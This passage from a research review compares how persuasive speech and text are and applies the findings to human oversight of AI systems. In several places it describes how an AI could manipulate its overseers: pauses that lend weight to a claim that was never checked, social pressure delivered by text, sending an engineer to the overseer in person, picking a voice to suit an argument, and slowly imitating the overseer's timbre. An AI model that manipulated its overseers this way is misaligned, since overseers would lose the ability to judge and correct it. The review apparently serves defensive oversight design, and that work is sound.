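Transcripts of speech can read badly, so in the next two experiments Schroeder and colleagues also had the speakers type their views. The speakers supported candidates in the 2016 US presidential primaries and general election. People who disagreed with the speakers still rated them higher on the same traits after hearing or watching them than after reading their views, by *d* = 0.46 among voters in the primaries and *d* = 0.36 just before the general election. The difference appeared less reliably when people agreed with the speaker.

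This seems to conflict with Chaiken's thesis, in which readers rated the law student as more expert than listeners or viewers did. The most likely reason is that Chaiken's speaker was an actor delivering a prepared text, while Schroeder and colleagues recorded people explaining what they thought. Spontaneous speech has pauses and changes of pitch that listeners may take as signs of thinking.

The experiment on the primaries also included four exploratory questions about persuasion. People who disagreed with the speaker averaged 2.49 out of 6 on these after hearing or watching the message and 2.10 after reading it (*d* = 0.29). But only two of the questions asked how persuasive the message was and how far people thought their beliefs had changed. The other two asked how hard the speaker had thought and how rational the speaker's beliefs were, so the score partly measures how thoughtful the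 speaker seemed rather than persuasion. Nobody rated their opinions both before and after the message. The gap is larger than the gain in agreement that Wittenberg and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence that anyone changed their mind.

The last experiment included a computer-generated voice reading the transcripts of the primary voters. Listeners heard that "someone" had read them aloud. Among people who disagreed with the speaker, the results for rationality and for warmth came apart:

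| Rating of the speaker | Human voice | Computer voice | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits related to reasoning | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Traits related to warmth and emotion | 0.37 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

On reasoning, the computer voice fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. On warmth, it did significantly worse than no voice. Its pitch varied less than half as much as the speakers' did, and further analysis suggested that the human voice's advantage most likely came from pitch variation and pauses. A synthetic voice that reproduced both should lose much of its disadvantage.

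Between people, this effect of voice is often welcome, because people who disagree with us do think, and a transcript makes that easy to forget. But an AI's designers, or the AI itself, can control its pauses. A thoughtful-sounding pause before "I still believe this is safe" could make an overseer take the claim more seriously even if no extra checking took place.

### Advice heard and advice read

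An overseer's job is more like approving recommendations than rating speakers. *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* (Reese, 2023), a Stanford study, compared spoken and written recommendations for products including brownies, blenders and beer in five online experiments with 6,103 adults. People were slightly but consistently more likely to follow the recommendations they heard. A human voice seemed more intelligent to them than an artificial one, but even the artificial voice was more persuasive than text.

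An early report from the project suggests that social presence was not the reason. Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019), in *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, had 724 people choose among three options after receiving a recommendation that was spoken, typed or handwritten. Participants followed the spoken advice more often than the handwritten advice, although its source seemed less human to them. If the published coefficient comes from a logistic regression, as its test statistic suggests, the odds of following the advice were about three times as high for spoken advice as for handwritten advice. That would be a large effect, so the result may be an overestimate, or handwriting may have been an unusually weak comparison.

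The researchers' explanation is that speech disappears, which creates an urge to act before the information is gone. To test this, they showed written recommendations one word at a time, with each word vanishing shortly after it appeared. Reese reports that people followed these recommendations as often as the audio ones. Part of the apparent effect of voice may therefore come from people being unable to look back at the message.

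Because spoken words vanish, they may simply make choosing harder, rather than make it feel urgent. *Not-so Easy Listening*, a study of shopping by voice, found that people have trouble comparing options they only hear, because they must hold them all in memory. They therefore choose the recommended item more often, but they also put off choosing more often, which a feeling of urgency would not produce. So difficulty seems to explain voice shopping better than urgency does, though urgency may still matter when the options are few and the message is short, as in the Stanford experiments.

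Both explanations suggest that, as a precaution, the overseer should see the options in writing while the AI speaks. Because the text stays available, the overseer doesn't have to hold the options in memory or feel that the information is slipping away. Written text would also help with longer material. In a summary of research on news, the American Marketing Association notes that listeners pay more attention than readers to sensational, often negative details. An overseer who only hears a risk assessment could remember one alarming detail and miss the routine caveat that matters more.

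The Stanford results don't extend easily to high-stakes approvals. Reese points out that the messages were short and simple and that people chose immediately afterwards. People also lose nothing by following a bad suggestion about beer. The closest parallel in oversight is probably a long series of small permission requests, where approving the AI's suggestion is the easiest option.

### What a fixed message leaves out

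None of these speakers could respond to the person they were trying to persuade. In a live conversation, a persuader can build rapport, and a voice or a face may help. *Listen for a change?*, a field experiment by Erik Santoro and colleagues, tested whether skilled, non-judgmental listening, one way of building rapport, makes persuasion more effective. Trained professional canvassers spoke by video for about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorised immigration. The experiment independently randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practised this kind of listening.

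The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the change was still there five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and process the conversation more, but the story worked just as well without it. With roughly 740 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could reliably detect an effect of about *d* = 0.15, so any benefit from listening was probably small. Porat concludes in *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds* that listening may play a smaller role in changing minds than people thought.

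Every conversation took place on video, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. It does weaken the case that an avatar would persuade people by making them feel heard. Greater liking didn't bring a matching gain in persuasion, just as greater belief didn't with political video. But ten minutes with a stranger may be too short for liking to matter, and an overseer might talk to the same AI every day.

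Adapting what one says is different from listening warmly, and it doesn't require a voice. Hackenburg and colleagues studied text chats in which 48% of people who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In a conversation, the AI can answer the particular objection holding someone back, which a recording or transcript can't do.

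Conversation could also change the ranking of channels. Chaiken's listeners did badly with the hard message partly because they couldn't ask what "wage accretion" meant. If they could have interrupted, audio might have been as persuasive as text. An AI that can interpret tone can also learn more from a spoken reply than from a typed one. If someone says "I suppose so" hesitantly, the AI can tell where to press next.

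Because these experiments use the same message in every channel, they also don't measure the effect of differences in information rate. Chaiken's readers had three minutes to spare, and an AI writing to an overseer could use that time to present more arguments.

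## Requests and orders given in person, by phone and in writing

Much of an overseer's work is answering requests. An AI may ask for permission to run a command, more computing time or a signature on a release, and the overseer can agree without changing any opinion, which psychologists call compliance. Channels seem to affect compliance much more than they affected attitudes in the experiments with fixed messages. But many of the largest differences come from comparing a channel with someone who is physically present, which an AI on a screen can't be.

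### Orders from an absent experimenter

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order members of the public to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to 450 volts, in what they took to be a study of learning. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. Milgram ran 23 versions with 20 or 40 people each, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, reanalysed 21 of them. These six matter most here:

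| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter stays in the room | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter stays, but the participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |
| Two actors posing as participants defy the experimenter | 4 of 40 |
| Participant reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |

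Obedience fell by 40 percentage points when the experimenter left a phone number, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The difference in obedience between the phone number and the recorded instructions could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from these figures whether a recorded voice has some of the authority of a live one.

Milgram reported that the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. But Haslam and colleagues, who used Milgram's notes, say the experimenter told the participant to carry on alone and left a phone number. If the experimenter and participant rarely spoke, the comparison reflects the effect of the experimenter's absence more than that of the telephone.

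Milgram reported that some participants assured the experimenter over the phone that they were raising the voltage while they kept using the weakest shock. They could do this because he couldn't see them. An overseer would find it harder to pretend to comply with an AI's request for approval, since the AI could soon detect whether approval had been given.

Across the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, the experimenter's absence cut the odds of obeying by about two-thirds, after Haslam and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the versions. Letting participants choose the voltage cut the odds by 94%. A clear order therefore mattered more than a nearby authority, and an AI can give a clear order in writing. A person overseeing an AI is also like the participants who only read the questions while someone else gave the shocks, because the AI carries out whatever the overseer approves.

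Later research has made Milgram's figures less certain. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four standard "prods" he was supposed to use when people hesitated. Many participants also seem to have doubted the set-up, and Milgram's notes suggest that some versions were hard to take seriously. The extra prods make it especially hard to compare channels. An experimenter who has left the room can't see anyone hesitate, so part of the 40-point drop may be due to people hearing less urging.

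People still seem willing to obey, as they were in the 1960s. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a recent experiment that stopped at 150 volts, 36 of 40 people in one condition and 31 of 40 in the other pressed every switch.

A voice on the phone can also be enough to make people obey when following such orders is a normal part of their job. In a hospital study that the psychiatrist Charles Hofling published in 1966, a stranger phoned nurses, said he was a doctor and asked them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug that the researchers had invented. Hospital guidelines forbade this, but 21 of 22 nurses would have given the dose. Hofling didn't test the same order in person, so we can't tell from the study whether using the phone reduced compliance. An overseer who approves an AI's requests all day may be more like these nurses than like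 Milgram's participants, who had never met the experimenter before.

### The same request in person and by email

*Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016) compared favours asked face to face with favours asked by email. In the first experiment, 45 students each predicted how many of ten strangers at their university would agree to fill in a questionnaire, then asked them either in person or by email, with nearly the same script. In the second, requesters asked people to correct a document for free, but only people who had just agreed to fill in a questionnaire for $1.

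| Request | Channel | Predicted to agree | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, ten strangers | In person | 5.08 | 7.15 |
| Questionnaire, ten strangers | Email | 5.53 | 0.21 |
| Correcting a document, seven people | In person | 4.43 | 5.43 |
| Correcting a document, seven people | Email | 4.10 | 2.43 |

The students in the first experiment expected about half the strangers to agree, whether asked in person or by email. In person, 72% agreed, compared with about 2% by email, or roughly 4 people out of 190. Roghanizad and Bohns describe the people asked in person as 34 times more likely to comply.

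That ratio is probably so high largely because people easily ignore emails from strangers. The university's ethics board had the researchers stop collecting data early because it worried that students were spamming each other. The second experiment counted only people who had responded to the paid offer, and the ratio fell to 2.2. Its email figure is less reliable, because only 44 of the 210 people emailed filled in the questionnaire, and Roghanizad and Bohns estimated the figure by drawing repeated samples from those 44. The second experiment is still the better guide to oversight, because an overseer is supposed to read every request.

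The requesters correctly expected that people would find it more awkward to refuse in person, but they predicted no difference in trust. In fact, people trusted the requester more in person (an average rating of 5.66) than by email (4.37). A student on campus looks more harmless than an unexpected email. An AI that has worked reliably for months could earn similar trust through text alone.

The poor predictions matter because someone who designs an oversight process may also assume that the channel makes little difference to how often people say yes.

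### The same favour by video, audio and email

Roghanizad and Bohns later tested channels closer to those an AI can use. According to *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021), 490 people asked 1,490 respondents to proofread half a page of text.

In *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email*, Reynolds (2022) describes two experiments. In one, participants asked five friends for help in person, by video call, by audio call, or with a recorded video or audio message. Asking in person worked significantly better than every other channel. In the other, audio and video calls both worked better than email. In comments that beSpacific reproduces from *Fast Company*, Bohns puts the advantage of asking in person over calls at 67%, and that of calls over email at 86%.

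Video had no clear advantage over audio in this study, and a video call did significantly worse than a visit. Some research would hide the difference between video calls and visits because it counts both as face-to-face. *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect*, for example, defines face-to-face interaction as any communication in which people can see their partner's face.

The participants again underestimated the channel's effect. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Need a Favor?* reports that they expected differences to be "quite small, or nonexistent", but the differences were large. Bohns says people often agree to things they would rather not do because "they feel bad saying 'no' in the moment". This would account for the gap between calls and email, since people have to answer a caller on the spot, but not an email. It fits less well with the gap between calls and visits, because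 people have to respond immediately in both.

Neither experiment tested typed chat. An AI that asks for approval in a chat window and stops work until it gets an answer puts some of the same pressure on people as a caller does. The 86% difference between calls and email therefore probably overstates what an AI would gain by switching from chat to voice.

### Getting people to vote

Election campaigns have tested requests on a much larger scale, and researchers can check public records to see who voted. Mann and Haenschen's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* reanalysed 240 field experiments in the United States, separating midterm and presidential elections from local elections, primaries and others that attract less attention. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to turnout.

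| Method | Averaged over | Lower-interest elections | Midterm and presidential elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit at the door | People reached | 4.58 | 3.05 |
| Call from a volunteer | People reached | 3.62 | 2.28 |
| Call from a paid caller | People reached | 1.66 | 0.74 |
| Recorded call | People targeted | 0.58 | Too few experiments |
| Letter with social pressure | People targeted | 2.45 | 1.38 |
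| Other letter | People targeted | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Text from a stranger | People targeted | 0.58 | 0.22 |

The second column matters because nobody can observe who reads a letter or a text. Canvassers reach about 25 to 30% of the people on their list, and volunteer callers reach 10 to 12%. In a midterm or presidential election, visits therefore produce about eight extra voters per thousand people on the list, and volunteer calls produce two or three. Letters that apply social pressure produce 14 per thousand.

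The effect on people reached is more relevant to oversight, and by that measure door-to-door canvassing is only modestly more effective than a call from a volunteer, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges. An early experiment by Alan Gerber and Donald Green suggested a larger difference. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, quotes their conclusion that callers and canvassers gave the same information but only the canvassers changed behaviour. The larger set of experiments shows that calls work too, especially when volunteers make them.

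On the phone, volunteers were two to three times as effective as paid callers, so the quality of the conversation seems to matter at least as much as the difference between a call and a visit. A recorded call, which has a voice but no conversation, did no better than a text from a stranger. That comparison is tentative because it rests on only five experiments with recorded calls and six with texts, but it suggests that adding a voice to a fixed reminder has little effect.

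The wording of a letter made a larger difference than most changes of channel. Letters that applied social pressure, for example by reminding recipients that voting records are public, were about five times as effective as other letters. In midterm and presidential elections, these letters had a larger effect on each reader than canvassers had on each person they reached, if fewer than 45% of recipients read the letters. An AI limited to text could apply the same kind of pressure by mentioning who else will see that the overseer held up a release.

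Text messages from strangers have small effects. The biggest trial covered about 7.1 million people, and its messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points (Northeastern Global News, *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*, 2026). Messages that only told people to vote early led them to vote sooner but did not raise turnout.

Texts from friends may raise turnout much more than texts from strangers. In *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues studied an app that lets people remind their friends to vote and that randomly skipped some of the friends they planned to text. Among people who got a message only if the app didn't skip them, a message raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.3, but even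 the low end is above the average for texts from strangers. A familiar AI colleague might have a similar advantage, but the study didn't test messages from an AI.

The ranking of methods also varies between countries. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* found substantially smaller effects of canvassing than in the United States, and none in two Danish experiments. In four other Danish experiments, with more than 300,000 voters, text messages raised turnout by 0.74 percentage points. Being physically present evidently doesn't by itself give canvassers a fixed advantage.

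### Long conversations at the door and by phone

Most get-out-the-vote contacts are brief, but Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested conversations of about ten minutes. Canvassers listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters. The researchers measured attitudes rather than compliance, but they had canvassers discuss the same subject, prejudice against transgender people, both at the door and by phone.

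Attitudes shifted by *d* = 0.08 among everyone who came to the door, and by *d* = 0.04 in the phone experiment. The phone effect was apparently smaller mainly because many people hung up before the conversation began. Among those who did start talking, the estimates were 0.10 at the door and 0.08 by phone, a difference far too small for these experiments to establish. An overseer whose job is to listen to the AI wouldn't have the protection of hanging up early.

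The effects found in door-to-door studies also differ by more than that. *Durably reducing transphobia*, which used a similar approach, found an effect of 0.16, twice as large as the effect in the later experiment.

The canvassers' words made more difference than their presence. In an experiment about unauthorised immigrants, conversations that used the usual arguments without exchanging stories had no detectable effect (*d* = 0.02), while those that also included stories produced a shift of 0.08 that lasted at least four months. The conversations without stories were shorter, at 5 minutes rather than 11, which could explain part of the gap. But in the experiments about transgender people, canvassers who only showed a video of someone else's story did as well as those who exchanged their own. An AI could show the same video or type out the same story.

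### How much of this an AI could reproduce

Combining Bohns's two ratios gives a rough idea of how much of the human effect an AI cannot reproduce. If 30 of 100 friends agreed to a favour by email, about 56 would agree on a call and 93 in person. Asking in person instead of on a call would then account for 37 of the 63 extra agreements. The ratios come from separate experiments, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that more than half of the advantage of asking in person rather than by email depends on physical presence, which neither a voice nor an avatar provides.

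A synthetic voice might not get all of the remaining 26 either. People feel bad about refusing a friend because the friend may be hurt, and they may care less about disappointing a machine. If so, they would refuse an AI more easily in every channel, and the choice between text and voice would matter less.

The effects on turnout were small, but an AI might have a larger effect on approvals, because voting often takes a trip to a polling station, whereas approving a request takes a click. Signing an online petition is similarly easy, and the AI systems in the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had much larger effects than any of these turnout methods, without any physical presence.

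An AI limited to text could also get a person to make its request face to face. For example, it could convince an engineer in writing that a release is urgent, and the engineer could then go to the overseer's desk and wait for an answer. To prevent this, the organisation would need to require colleagues to submit such requests in writing too, and give the overseer time to answer them.

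## Experiments comparing AI by text and by voice

To measure how an AI's effect on people changes when it speaks instead of writes, researchers have to randomly assign people to text or voice, because people who choose voice may differ from people who choose text. For example, *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) compared text and voice across 957 debates in which an AI argued against students about their course cases. Students produced a wider range of ideas by voice, but they chose the channel for each debate and may have chosen voice when they already had more to say.

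Few experiments have randomised people between AI text and AI speech and compared how persuasive or believable each was. The main ones used product recommendations or short factual answers. Experiments that use only voice are often larger and closer to a real attempt at persuasion. They can show that a talking AI changes minds, but not whether the same AI would have been more persuasive in writing.

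### Product recommendations and answers read aloud

In *Is voice really persuasive?*, 450 people used a virtual assistant that typed, one that spoke, or one that spoke and also displayed the exchange in writing. People found the typing assistant more human-like than either of the speaking ones, although the Amsterdam researchers had expected a voice to make an assistant seem more human and therefore more persuasive. The more human-like an assistant seemed, the more people liked the brand and the more willing they were to buy. The extra effort of following speech also put people on their guard.

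Both results count against voice, but the link between seeming human and selling well is only a correlation. The experimenters controlled the channel but did not control how human each assistant seemed, and people who already liked the brand may have rated everything about the assistant generously. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 150 people, so by Lehr's rule the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.33 or more.

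A later Amsterdam experiment got the opposite result by improving the voice. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2025), 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera. The agent used text, a standard synthetic voice, or a voice whose prosody matched what the listener already knew. People normally stress what is new and pass quickly over the rest. If a customer asks which camera has a long zoom, a shop assistant says "the *small* one has a long zoom", and stressing "zoom" instead would sound odd.

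People had a better opinion of the brand after hearing the voice with well-fitted prosody than after reading text. They also found the voice more human and more personal, and these perceptions statistically accounted for the advantage. But each group had only about 71 people, so an observed difference had to reach roughly *d* = 0.33 to be significant, and if the true advantage is smaller, the experiment overestimated it.

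The largest direct comparison, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), measured whether people believed what they were told. In the study, 2,165 American adults clicked on 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same scripted answers, and about half also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Those who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the system as more human-like, although the voice added no evidence.

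The increase was larger than average for answers about health and smaller for answers about medication and careers. With 43,300 ratings, even a tiny increase would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't make the effect important. The voice had no significant overall effect on how trustworthy people found the system, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. Each channel had over a thousand people, so any effect on overall trust was probably small.

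The result about checking is the most reassuring one for an overseer, because someone who finds a report convincing but checks it anyway will still catch the error. However, Cohn and colleagues only asked people whether they would check, and an overseer late in the day may not do what they would say in a survey.

Cohn and colleagues also varied whether the system called itself "I" or "the system". This didn't change how human it seemed overall. Using "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but made answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Wording can therefore also affect trust, even if an organisation removes the voice.

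### How voice quality might explain the differences

Voorveld and colleagues suggest that synthetic speech has to reach a certain quality before people hear it as human-like. A flat voice reminds listeners that a machine is talking, whereas readers can imagine whatever tone they like. This would explain why the earlier Amsterdam voice did worse than text and the one with better prosody did better. It also fits the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues in which a monotonous computer voice made a speaker seem less warm than a transcript did. Well-placed stress may also make speech easier to follow, which would reduce the effort that made people wary.

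Cohn and colleagues cite a study from 2000 that doesn't fit a simple threshold. Pairs of people cooperated better when a speech synthesiser read out their messages than when they used text chat, even though synthesisers were much worse then than in 2022. But the partners were people, so even a poor voice may have helped by reminding each of them that another person was there.

The tasks also differed. Cohn and colleagues added a voice to the text and had participants click on their questions, so the system could not mishear them. One of the earlier Amsterdam voice assistants also kept the text on screen and still seemed less human than text alone, so the on-screen text can't fully explain the conflicting results. Voice quality is a plausible reason, but confirming it would take a larger experiment that tests several voices on the same task.

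If quality is the reason, the age of these systems matters a lot. The earlier Amsterdam paper appeared in December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, so its assistant predates the current generation of chatbots. The Cohn experiment used a standard Google voice reading a script. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models that listen and speak at the same time and can follow pauses, interruptions and changes of pace. OpenAI made them the default for ChatGPT's voice users in July 2026.

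Voices like these have probably lost the handicap that the 2022 assistant had, so an organisation shouldn't rely on a synthetic voice to put its overseers on guard. But a synthetic voice that merely matches a human one might be only slightly more persuasive than text, since real people on video were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more persuasive than their transcripts in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues.

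### Conversations by voice alone

OpenAI ran one of the first large tests of a talking AI, using GPT-4o, a model it has since retired. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races took part. Some heard audio clips and others had a spoken conversation, and the speaker was either the AI or a human. The AI's clips shifted hypothetical party preferences 78% as much as the human clips did, and its conversations shifted them 65% as much as the human conversations did.

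OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's voice as low and that of its text as just above the threshold for medium. These ratings don't show that text is more persuasive, because the two tests measured different things. In the text test, OpenAI measured opinions on political topics and compared the AI's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI did better in three of twelve cases, but not overall. A model could persuade people equally well in both channels, yet score well against an article and poorly against a live speaker.

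Human voices also had the advantage in *AI vs. Human Voices* (2024), an experiment in which 228 people heard a message correcting myths about COVID-19 vaccines. Listeners found the human voice more credible, and it changed their attitudes more, especially when the message told a story. Stories depend heavily on delivery, so better speech synthesis would probably make the most difference there.

In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues studied longer spoken conversations with 616 people in the UK. Participants rated feminism from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"), talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers either instructed the AI to defend one side if it could or gave it no instructions about which side to take. They never told it to persuade. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

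| AI's instructions | Shift compared with the control group | Conversations in which the AI added facts or examples | Conversations in which it engaged with the person's initial reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend "not far enough" | −0.96 | 98% | 85% |
| Take no particular side | −0.37 | 73% | 74% |
| Defend "too far" | +0.38 | 88% | 52% |

All three shifts were statistically significant. Participants' opinions had a standard deviation of 2.68 beforehand, so the largest shift was about *d* = 0.36 and the other two about *d* = 0.14. The largest equals 9.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale, which is substantial for an AI that wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Frantzi and colleagues didn't measure whether this shift lasted.

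The AI used the same synthetic voice, with the same instruction to sound cheerful, for both sides of the argument. The gap between 0.96 and 0.38 must therefore come mostly from the arguments or the audience rather than the voice. When the AI defended "too far" to people who disagreed, it addressed their reasons in only 24.5% of conversations and often changed the subject. Frantzi and colleagues think the model argued better for the position it already favoured. They acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for the other side, and that some people may have given the answer they thought was socially acceptable.

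Sycophancy had no clear connection with changes of opinion. Frantzi and colleagues used another AI model to identify it, and defined it as reinforcing a person's view without really challenging it. Opinions changed by almost the same amount in sycophantic conversations as in others (a difference of −0.05 points). However, the published percentages imply that only about 40 of the 452 conversations weren't sycophantic. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.54 to 0.44, so the effect of sycophancy could still have been as large as the AI's whole effect when it defended "too far".

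Sycophancy made conversations feel more persuasive, by 1.7 points out of 10. People found the AI about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although its actual effect on them differed a lot between the two sides. An organisation would therefore learn little by asking its overseers whether the AI has been influencing them.

### No test of one current model in both channels

No experiment published by early December 2026 compares how much the same current model persuades people by text and by voice. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice with text as "sparse" and cite only the camera experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues used only text in their large comparison of AI with expert human persuaders. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a four-week trial that assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive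 voice, but the trial was mainly about the psychological effects of regular use.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt at this comparison. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, argued against people's views on subjects such as whether social media makes people stupid. One group of 32 people typed, while another 24 could speak and heard the AI's replies. Both groups' views shifted more than those of a control group that discussed something unrelated.

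Moore and colleagues wanted to trace how beliefs change during a conversation, and they don't report a test of audio against text. With groups of 32 and 24 people, such a test could reliably detect only a difference of about *d* = 0.76 or more, far larger than any plausible effect of the channel. The published totals imply that the control group had only nine people. The audio group also saw a transcript during the conversation, so the study shows that GPT-5 can persuade people when it speaks and writes at once, but it doesn't show what the voice contributed.

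The table puts these experiments in order of publication.

| Experiment | AI and voice | Channels | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) | Virtual assistant from before ChatGPT | Text against voice | Attitude to a brand, intention to buy |
| Cohn and colleagues (2024) | Scripted answers, standard Google voice | Text against text plus voice | Perceived accuracy, trust |
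| *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) | GPT-4o | Separate tests of text and voice | Political opinions by text, party preference by voice |
| Voorveld and colleagues (2025) | Agent with standard or well-fitted prosody | Text against voice | Attitude to a brand |
| Moore and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5 with a separate speech program | Text group and audio group, not compared | Agreement with a claim |
| Frantzi and colleagues (2026) | GPT-4o with a separate speech program | Voice only | Opinion on feminism |

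The missing experiment wouldn't have to be very large. In the study by Frantzi and colleagues, people's earlier ratings explained most of the variation in their later ones, so groups of about 150 gave a standard error of only 0.16 points. A study can reliably detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors (the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from Lehr's rule), which is 0.45 points here. If switching to text changed the strongest effect by a quarter, or 0.24 points, detecting that change would take about 3.5 times as many people, or a little over 500 in each channel.

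Deciding what to hold constant is harder. Frantzi and colleagues limited each spoken reply to 125 tokens, or roughly 95 words, whereas the AI systems in the text conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged 294 words per reply. The spoken conversations contained about 1,310 words, including what the person said. An AI writing 294-word replies would pass that total with its fifth reply.

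An experiment that gave each channel ten minutes would also compare different amounts of argument. If the AI manipulated people more effectively by text, the reason could be that it said more. An experiment that fixed the number of words would isolate the effect of the voice. An organisation deciding whether to turn off an AI's voice needs both results, because it could also cap the length of the text.

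### Tone and gender

Someone has to choose how a speaking AI sounds. *Voice Persuades* (2019) reports four experiments with human speakers and argues that people can gain influence by changing their tone, even though persuasive wording often fails. Chaiken compared confident and hesitant delivery and found no significant difference, but the study could have missed a modest one.

Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, tested AI voices in five field experiments with 123,946 calls to customers. They found no voice that worked best for everyone. Gentle and stern tones both did better than a coquettish one, while the apparent age of the voice made no overall difference. Plain statements did better than ordinary or rhetorical questions.

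The best voice also depended on the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekend. Some of these patterns may be due to chance, since the researchers looked at many combinations. But if even a few are real, an AI that can choose a voice for each listener has an advantage over one with a fixed voice. Giving an AI that choice would also be easy. In the four-week ChatGPT trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a short paragraph of instructions switched the voice from "formal, composed, and efficient" to "delightful, spirited, and captivating". An organisation that wants its overseers to talk to an AI by voice could set the tone in advance and prevent the AI from changing it.

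A pleasant voice could also weaken people's sense of danger. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that human-like voices made assistants more enjoyable, and that people who enjoyed them more perceived less security risk and had less intention to stop using them. Cohn and colleagues found that a voice had no effect on perceived risk, but the two results are compatible because they asked how serious a wrong answer would be, not whether the assistant itself was a threat. The Kansas result is more worrying for oversight, since an overseer has to be willing to shut the AI off.

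*The Sound of Persuasion* reports another experiment, this one on the gender of the voice, in which 4,300 American adults talked by phone with an AI that tried to change their minds on a political topic. The researchers gave every AI caller the same prompt and randomly assigned it a male or female voice. Studies of human persuaders often find that men have more influence, but men and women also tend to argue differently, so it is hard to separate the effect of the voice from that of the words.

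Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that the voice's gender made no meaningful difference overall. About 2,150 people heard each voice, enough for a simple comparison to reliably detect an effect of around *d* = 0.09, so any general advantage for male voices is probably tiny. However, female voices, unlike male voices, lost influence when used to argue for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. Listeners evidently applied human stereotypes to a synthetic voice, as people did to computers in research reviewed by Nass and Moon.

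An AI could exploit such stereotypes by choosing a voice that suits its argument, though the result for the average call suggests that it would usually gain little. The experiment did not test text. If text hides the speaker's apparent gender, it would remove the mismatch between voice and argument, and an AI that had been using a poorly matched voice would become slightly more persuasive.

Accent may matter mainly when the AI has already performed well. Cohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which people invested more money with a system that had a standard southern British accent than with systems that had regional accents, but only if the system had been giving them good returns. An overseer could react similarly to an AI with a long record of good work, and a single bad request from such an AI would also be the hardest to notice.

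### Voices that resemble the listener's

An AI can also imitate the person it is talking to. Kimberly Hyun, who studies marketing, found that people were more easily persuaded by voices whose timbre resembled their own, according to the University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026). Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two voices even at the same pitch and volume.

In over 7,000 pitches on *Shark Tank*, a television programme on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money, entrepreneurs did better when their voices were closer to those of the investors. This comparison isn't randomised, and people with similar voices are often of the same sex and a similar age, so investors may have been responding to those similarities. In more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, voices closer to the average for the target audience raised more money. Hyun also ran four experiments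 with advertisements, in which people trusted voices similar to their own more. The experiments are better evidence that the voice itself matters, but trusting an advertisement is very different from approving an AI's request.

Hyun's method needs less than ten seconds of audio to analyse a voice, and scammers can clone a voice from a similarly short sample. An overseer who speaks to an AI would supply enough audio in the first exchange. If the AI controlled its own speech, it could then shift its timbre towards the overseer's too gradually for the overseer to notice. No one has published a test of an AI doing this during a conversation, so the size of the risk is unknown, but giving the AI a fixed voice would rule it out.

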